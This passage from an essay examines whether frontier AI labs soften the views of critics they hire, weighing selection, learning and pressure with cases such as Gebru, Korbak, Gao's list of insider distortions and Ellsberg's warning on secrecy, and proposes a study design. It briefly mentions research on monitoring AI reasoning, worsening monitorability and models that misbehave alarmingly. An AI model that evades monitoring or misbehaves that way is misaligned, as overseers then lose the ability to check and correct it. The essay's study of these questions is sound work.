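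At OpenAI, Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that describe the tests and known dangers of new models. It was a natural job for him, since Upturn had also tried to tell the public how algorithms affect people. But a company's product schedule determines what its safety reports cover and when they are due, whereas an outside watchdog makes those choices itself.

Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Unlike the three dismissed researchers, Robinson was not publicly accused of breaking a rule, so the disagreement is only about how the company behaved. But "broken" is a broad word, and a specific example, such as a report he wanted to change but could not, would tell readers more. Someone with his career may also expect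 more public argument than a company racing its competitors will allow.

### Critics who stayed at Microsoft Research

Companies and academic critics can also coexist for years. Microsoft Research has a long tradition of open publication and has employed social scientists who write critically about the technology industry. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri worked there when they published *Ghost Work* (2019), about the poorly protected workers who label data and check content so that software appears to work by itself. One of the four labor platforms they studied was Microsoft's. Kate Crawford also worked there when she published *Atlas of AI* (2021), which traces the industry's dependence on mining, cheap labor and mass data collection.

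Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades*, which she co-wrote, came out in early 2018. *Gender Shades* tested three programs, including Microsoft's, which misclassified the gender of about 21% of darker-skinned women. The result was embarrassing for her employer but led to no public fight, and within months Microsoft announced that it had improved the program. Her departure from Google, less than three years later, followed a paper that did not report a failure by any particular Google product.

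The two companies may have had different rules, but the papers also asked for different things. Microsoft responded to *Gender Shades* by training its program on more varied faces. The paper on language models questioned whether companies should keep making them bigger, a concern Google could not address with a better dataset. Similarly, the security researcher's executives paid for repairs but never answered her recommendation to withdraw the product.

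Gebru's position had also changed. At Microsoft she was a temporary researcher and an MIT coauthor led the work, while at Google she managed people and was already disputing diversity issues with the company. Comparing one person's experience at two companies can suggest an explanation but hardly prove it.

Microsoft's tolerance also depended on where in the company people worked. In 2023, as part of much wider cuts, the company laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply its principles. Researchers who wrote books had little to do with product launches. A critic in a research division may be freer to publish because fewer decisions depend on her, which suits a scholar but not someone who joined to change the products.

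The lack of a public break doesn't prove that nobody at Microsoft Research softened a chapter, since authors rarely disclose what they leave out. Still, *Ghost Work* includes the company's own platform, a subject that researchers protecting their employer would probably have cut first.

### Professors who keep their university posts

Some academics avoid choosing between a lab and a university. Stanford Data Science lists Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, who joined OpenAI in 2024, as both the company's chief economist and a professor at Duke University. An MIT biography adds that he is on leave from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. He had moved between universities and government before, including a senior economic post in the Biden White House, so his prior identity was partly that of an official. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, joined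 OpenAI in 2025 and kept his university post. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, went on leave to join Anthropic in 2026.

If OpenAI blocked an important paper, Chatterji could return to his post at Duke without looking for a job, so he risks less by objecting than a colleague who had given up a professorship. Universities also judge professors partly by their published work, which gives him some reason to insist on publishing. But his post gives him no rights over OpenAI's data, so back at Duke he could write whatever he liked about AI and wages, though without the records of what millions of people had asked ChatGPT to do.

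The academic title may also make a lab's research look more independent than it is. A legislator who sees "Duke University" under an economist's name may assume that the university's rules on academic freedom cover the work, even though the company's contract governs it. A paper can easily correct this by stating who had the right to review it and whether they asked for changes.

Unlike Ball and Carlsmith, who disclosed the terms for their writing, none of these three professors is known to have disclosed the terms on which he can publish research. So the best comparison is between the works that tested what each employer would tolerate.

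| Who and where | What is known about the right to publish | What tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google | Internal approval, with extra review of sensitive topics from 2020 | A paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google told them to withdraw |
| Cunningham, OpenAI | No public terms | No named paper; he found it increasingly difficult to publish good work |
| Gray and Suri, Microsoft Research | A tradition of open publication | A book that covered Microsoft's own labor platform |
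| Lupsasca, OpenAI and Vanderbilt | No public terms | A physics paper that showed off OpenAI's model |

Lupsasca's paper, written with four coauthors in early 2026, concerned how particles called gluons scatter, and one of OpenAI's models had proposed its central formula. He could keep working as a physicist and publish with colleagues at Harvard and Cambridge while advertising OpenAI's product. The paper doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a professor whose results were bad for its business. An economist who studies which workers lose their jobs to AI will probably find that out sooner than a physicist.

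### What people took with them

A public break often shows that the company failed to change the person, but a firing can also produce a critic. Mitchell was a respected industry scientist until 2021 and became far better known afterward for criticizing the industry. If someone starts attacking a company only after it fires her, her criticism may be sincere and well-founded without being part of the identity she had when she joined.

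A safer comparison is between what people wrote before joining and what they wrote on leaving. Gebru clearly continued her earlier work. She was publishing on bias in commercial systems before she worked at Google, and in 2021 she founded an independent research institute to carry on. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the position paper on monitorability before they joined OpenAI, and they asked for the same thing more forcefully in the letter they signed on leaving. They wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. They may have been more forceful partly because monitorability had got worse in the meantime and Korbak had worked on finding out why.

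In these cases the person kept the prior identity, but the organization did not retain it. This differs from recasting, in which the person stays and her opposition fades. The job may also become narrower for the next person who holds it. METR's next contact after Korbak will probably have clearer rules, which Korbak and colleagues themselves requested, and perhaps less freedom to answer a question METR hadn't thought to put in writing.

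A company can keep much of an expert's work after dismissing the expert, however. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what an AI model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it fails. Google later dismissed Mitchell but still publishes model cards. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before the card that described its safety tests, so people were using the model before they could read about its risks.

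## Selection, learning and pressure as explanations of changed views

Korbak and Balesni left OpenAI asking for much the same thing they had wanted before they joined. People who distrust the labs worry more about critics who stay, and who after a few years sound like everyone else there. Their suspicion amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Critics who join a lab come to sound more like their new colleagues.
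2. The change happens after they join, and because they joined.
3. What they learn about AI at the lab does not account for it.
4. Pressure from money, friendship, status and secrecy does.

If all four are true, labs recast the critics they hire. The argument arrives at pressure by ruling out selection and learning, so it also depends on there being no other explanation, and there are a few. For example, the news about AI changes, and a critic with a demanding job on one subject has less time to write about others.

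### Sounding like worried colleagues

Critics who come to sound like their colleagues have become less critical only if those colleagues are complacent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of his criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated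 AI development.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building, and that such views are not fringe inside the companies.

A newcomer who absorbed these opinions could easily become more alarmed. Suppose a professor is known for showing that chatbots treat some groups of users unfairly, and thinks talk of extinction is a distraction. She joins a safety team, and a year later she puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She now sounds like her colleagues, but hardly anyone would say the lab had tamed her. The people who relied on her work on unfair treatment might still feel they had lost her.

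Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, so they may not be typical. People can also agree that AI is dangerous and keep building it. Coxon told Time that there was "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as they can. The first premise is more plausible if it concerns what critics ask of the company rather than how dangerous they think AI is, because a critic could keep a 10% estimate of the risk for years but no longer ask the lab to stop.

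### Who joins and who leaves

Labs probably prefer critics whose objections they can tolerate, and few people apply to a company they think should close. Critics like Ball, who expected no stark disagreements with OpenAI, may hold views similar to their colleagues' from the first day. An observer who starts watching later could mistake that similarity for an effect of the job.

Selection of this kind can't explain a change that happens after someone joins. But some critics may already be changing when a lab hires them. Suppose a columnist has called for a ban on advanced AI for five years. She begins to doubt that a ban could work, writes milder columns for a year, and then accepts a job at a lab. Comparing her old columns with what she writes as an employee would show a large change, most of which came before the offer. Her change of mind led to the job. (If she spent that year having dinner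 with the lab's researchers, the job may have started working on her early.)

Departures can also make a group's views appear to change. Suppose a lab hires 20 critics. Ten are firm dissenters, who think the lab should stop some of its main work, and ten are mild ones, who want it to do the same work more carefully. Over three years, five firm dissenters and two mild ones leave.

| | Firm | Mild | Share who are firm |
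|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Left | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Still there | 5 | 8 | 38% |

Firm dissenters fall from 50% to 38% of those present, although nobody has changed their mind. If nobody had left, the same fall would have required two or three of the ten firm dissenters to become mild. A journalist who interviewed only the 13 who stayed might conclude that the lab had softened their views. Another who interviewed only the seven who left would find that 71% were firm, and might conclude that people rediscover their principles when they leave. Following all 20, including those who left, would show that half were firm dissenters at the start and half still are.

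The lab may still be to blame, because the five firm dissenters may have left after managers ignored them for three years. It has lost half of its most serious internal opposition, whether or not it changed anyone's views. But a milder group is poor evidence that any particular employee has become milder.

### What insiders learn

The third premise is hard for an outsider to defend, because the evidence that might have changed a critic's mind is often confidential. For example, she might have thought a lab's safety tests were for show, then watched one delay a release that the public never heard about. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for leaving the labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), but acknowledged that staff have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. Carlsmith had allowed for this kind of learning when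 he joined Anthropic.

However, having secret information can make people worse at learning from anyone who doesn't have it. Daniel Ellsberg, a Rand Corporation analyst who had worked on Vietnam at the Pentagon, warned Henry Kissinger of this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter the White House and would soon receive clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

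Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first be exhilarated, and then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without knowing that the information existed. After about two weeks, he would get used to having it and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to discover that secret reports leave out a great deal, are often inaccurate, and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can.

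In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from people without clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would have to ask himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people with clearances find this so tiring that they stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they begin to think about what they want the other person to believe instead of whether he is right.

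An official in this state can dismiss an outsider's argument without finding a mistake in it. He can assume that the outsider would say something else with full information, whether the argument is good or bad. The same could happen to a critic who has just seen a lab's unreleased models. Her former allies' articles will seem out of date to her, and some of them will be. But an article can be six months behind on what models can do and still be right that the company has no good way to control them.

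About two years later, by Ellsberg's account, Kissinger complained that a group of Harvard scholars who had resigned as his consultants over the invasion of Cambodia "never had the clearances." Ellsberg pointed out that he himself had held clearances, as had Walt Rostow, who had Kissinger's post under President Johnson. Kissinger replied that Rostow was a fool. If Kissinger also dismissed people with clearances, the lack of clearances was probably not his real reason for ignoring the scholars.

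Ellsberg published this more than thirty years afterward, and it reflects fairly well on him. The Nation's review of the memoir, *Who Will Tell the People?*, questions how well he understood his relations with other people. For example, Ellsberg wrote that he was astonished to learn that Kissinger worried about his discretion, yet the same book describes his boss nearly losing patience with him in 1964 for telling another official about a restricted cable. Ellsberg's career is also a counterexample to any simple view of what access does, because he held high clearances for years and what he read in secret files helped turn him against the war.

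### Leo Gao's list

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that the labs' safety researchers work under conditions that badly distort their thinking. He listed six distortions:

- They have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or that the company can put into a product.
- If a method works now, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail.
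- They come to think that it is good for the company to go faster and win, which Gao considered a particular problem at Anthropic.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments.
- They find it easy to justify their work as a tiny change to something big, so they attempt fewer ambitious projects.
- They overestimate the value of knowledge inside the labs and dismiss work done outside them.

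The last of these is Ellsberg's warning applied to AI. A reader posted his speech to Kissinger under Gao's list, and someone replied that it matched their own experience. They added that the vast majority of lab employees have worked at one for less than two or three years, which on Ellsberg's timetable is too short to have learned the limits of what they know.

Gao's list is useful evidence because he still worked at OpenAI and had little to gain there by posting it. Most of it is one person's impression, but he suggested checking it against what lab employees fail to predict. He thought the typical employee often underestimates both how fast models will improve and how alarmingly they will misbehave. If working at a lab mainly taught people the truth about AI, employees should predict these things better than outsiders do. One reader objected that plenty of people outside the labs had also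 underestimated models' progress, so Gao's observation needs a comparison group before it can count for much.

Another reader agreed with Gao but pointed out that lab employees could accuse the outside safety community of distortions too, leaving each side with only its own assumptions. Gao accepted that the online forum where they were writing had distortions, roughly in the opposite direction. Since it is hard to find anywhere without them, he recommended spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

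The reader was wary of this advice, because a position isn't right just for being between two groups, and people can easily put themselves in the middle by choosing the two extremes afterward. Gao answered that he thought the forum was much closer to the truth than the labs, and that he didn't recommend the middle as a general rule.

Bengio's own history also suggests that the labs are not solely to blame. As a professor in Montreal, he played down colleagues' warnings about AI for years because, he writes, he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Wanting to believe in one's work may explain much of the influence that people attribute to owning lab shares, and critics who join a lab may feel this wish as soon as the work is theirs. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers, so his call for researchers to leave the labs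 is partly a recruitment drive.

### How pressure could reach a critic

Incentives at a lab can put pressure on researchers even when no manager disapproves of their work. In an earlier discussion, Gao said he had never received pushback at OpenAI for publishing research that drew attention to the risk of extinction. But he expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he considered important. He thought he was unusually willing to ignore such incentives, and guessed that most people who tried to do the same work would find OpenAI much less pleasant. A former colleague replied that he had received pushback there on several projects.

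Employees also now have a lot of money at stake. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million, and those shares would lose value if the public came to agree with the company's critics.

A habit of secrecy can keep people quiet even when no contract stops them from speaking. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, an essay on Ellsberg's website, describes officials who knew that the government was wrongly hiding facts from Congress or the public. They still found it very hard to speak out, because they had made the commitment to secrecy their own. Labs have real secrets to protect from thieves and foreign governments, so a conscientious critic might acquire the same habit and apply it to facts that are only embarrassing.

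Pressure and learning are also harder to separate than the third and fourth premises suggest. One person considering a job at Anthropic predicted that if he sounded like the company a year later, it would mostly be because he was already sympathetic and had learned from good discussions there. He trusted himself to resist the influence of the company's revenue. Someone replied that his colleagues might not have resisted it, in which case it would influence him indirectly through their opinions. Even a newcomer who refuses all shares can learn about AI every day from colleagues who own them.

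People's views after they leave may help to distinguish learning from pressure. One forum writer described a friend who had concluded, after a lot of soul-searching, that he was doing good alignment work at OpenAI. A few months after quitting, he was aghast at the concerns he had dismissed while there. If evidence had persuaded him to dismiss them, he would still have had that evidence after he left. But this is a secondhand story about one person, and he may have moved to a place where people expected him to react that way.

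### "You Will Be Assimilated"

Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. His June 2025 essay, *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, tells engineers never to take a job at one. The essay, which has a section headed "You Will Be Assimilated", argues that the labs are under overwhelming pressure to build more capable models, and that this pressure can distort everything their employees think, do and say.

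He argued that most of the labs' safety work either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to, though he did not expect managers to force safety researchers to work on capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. Even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for engineers who want higher scores. On this view, a lab can assimilate a researcher's work without changing her mind. This is quite close to recasting, and it doesn't require the first premise to be true of anything she says.

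Holly Elmore campaigns for a pause in AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she told safety-minded employees that one of them could not hope to influence a company of a thousand people, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

A reader accused Rogero of being fatalistic only about the labs. The reader argued that what a company's employees believe affects what it does, and that if the labs had even a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, someone who raised it to 20.01% would have done something enormously valuable. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody should join, but it doesn't show that the person who joins will stay the same. She might improve the lab's chances a little and also lose her willingness to oppose it.

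Another reader suspected that many people believe ordinary engineering will make AI safe because the belief lets them take exciting, well-paid jobs without feeling guilty. His opponent said he had heard the same accusation made against people who prefer theoretical safety research, which offers enjoyable nonprofit jobs. Both accusations might be true, but they don't help establish which kind of research works. They are reasons to trust people less when a conclusion suits them, and this applies to Rogero, whose conclusion suits his employer.

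Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of Elmore's critics, said that inevitable corruption did not match his impression of the people in their community. He also thought that working at a lab could leave people better informed about AI and give them a better platform to discuss it. In a similar discussion, one person guessed that about one in ten safety researchers who joined a lab would keep their purpose and make use of it. Another guessed well over one in ten, thinking of people who had gone into finance to give their salaries away and had mostly kept their values, but admitted having no data. Both may have known many such people, yet they disagreed about whether joining a lab usually goes wrong.

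A reader of Elmore's post suggested that people who join anyway live on much less than their salary, keep enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them reconsider or leave. These precautions would weaken the pressure from money and friendship but do little about secrecy.

### A test of the four premises

A researcher could get much better evidence than impressions by collecting the public statements of critics whom labs hired, covering, say, the two years before and the two years after each was hired. She would remove dates, names and employers from the statements, because coders who knew which ones came from a lab employee might see timidity in all of them. The coders would read the statements in random order and rate separately how dangerous the writer thinks AI is and how much the writer demands of the labs.

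She would then match each hire with a critic who stayed outside, as the German military study matched future soldiers with civilians. Both should work on the same subject, and before the hire their views should have been equally critical and moving in the same direction. Matching on direction would account for cases like the columnist who was already softening. A critic who declined an offer from the same lab would be an especially good match, because the lab had selected both.

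The comparison with matched outsiders matters because the danger may be growing, as one reader of Christiano's statement noted. Suppose the coders rate demands from 0 to 10, and the hires average 7 both before and after joining, while a series of accidents over the same period moves the outsiders from 7 to 9. The hires seem not to have changed, but they are two points less demanding than they would probably have been outside. If Gao is right that the outside community has its own distortions, some of that gap may come from pressure on the outsiders to sound alarmed. To find out which group was closer to the truth, the researcher would also have to collect predictions from both and see whose came true.

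She would have to keep following people who leave, or the departures alone could make the hires look milder. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* remarked that leavers' silence would be hard to interpret if they had signed non-disparagement agreements. She should ask all leavers whether they are free to speak, and count those who can't answer as missing data rather than as satisfied.

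Finally, she would record disagreements that are risky to voice, such as public opposition to the employer's lobbying. These are rare, and many happen in private. A lab that wanted to show it tolerated them could let her read the internal memos under a confidentiality agreement.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | When views change | Which views change | After the person leaves |
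|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before joining, or never | None because of the job, though the average among those still employed may shift | No change |
| Learning | After she sees particular evidence | Those the evidence bears on, even if the change is awkward for the lab | The new views mostly last |
| Pressure | Gradually, as she gains friends and shares | Mainly those that would cost the lab most | Some of the old views return |

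Most hires would probably show a mixture. There may be too few well-known critics at the labs for a precise answer. With 20 pairs, one or two angry resignations could move the average a lot.

Existing research covers part of this. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with AI safety experts and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. Neither study tracked how people's views changed when they took a job at a lab. Interviewing the same experts again would be an easy first step, especially if some have since joined labs and others have left, but 17 interviews could not separate learning from pressure.
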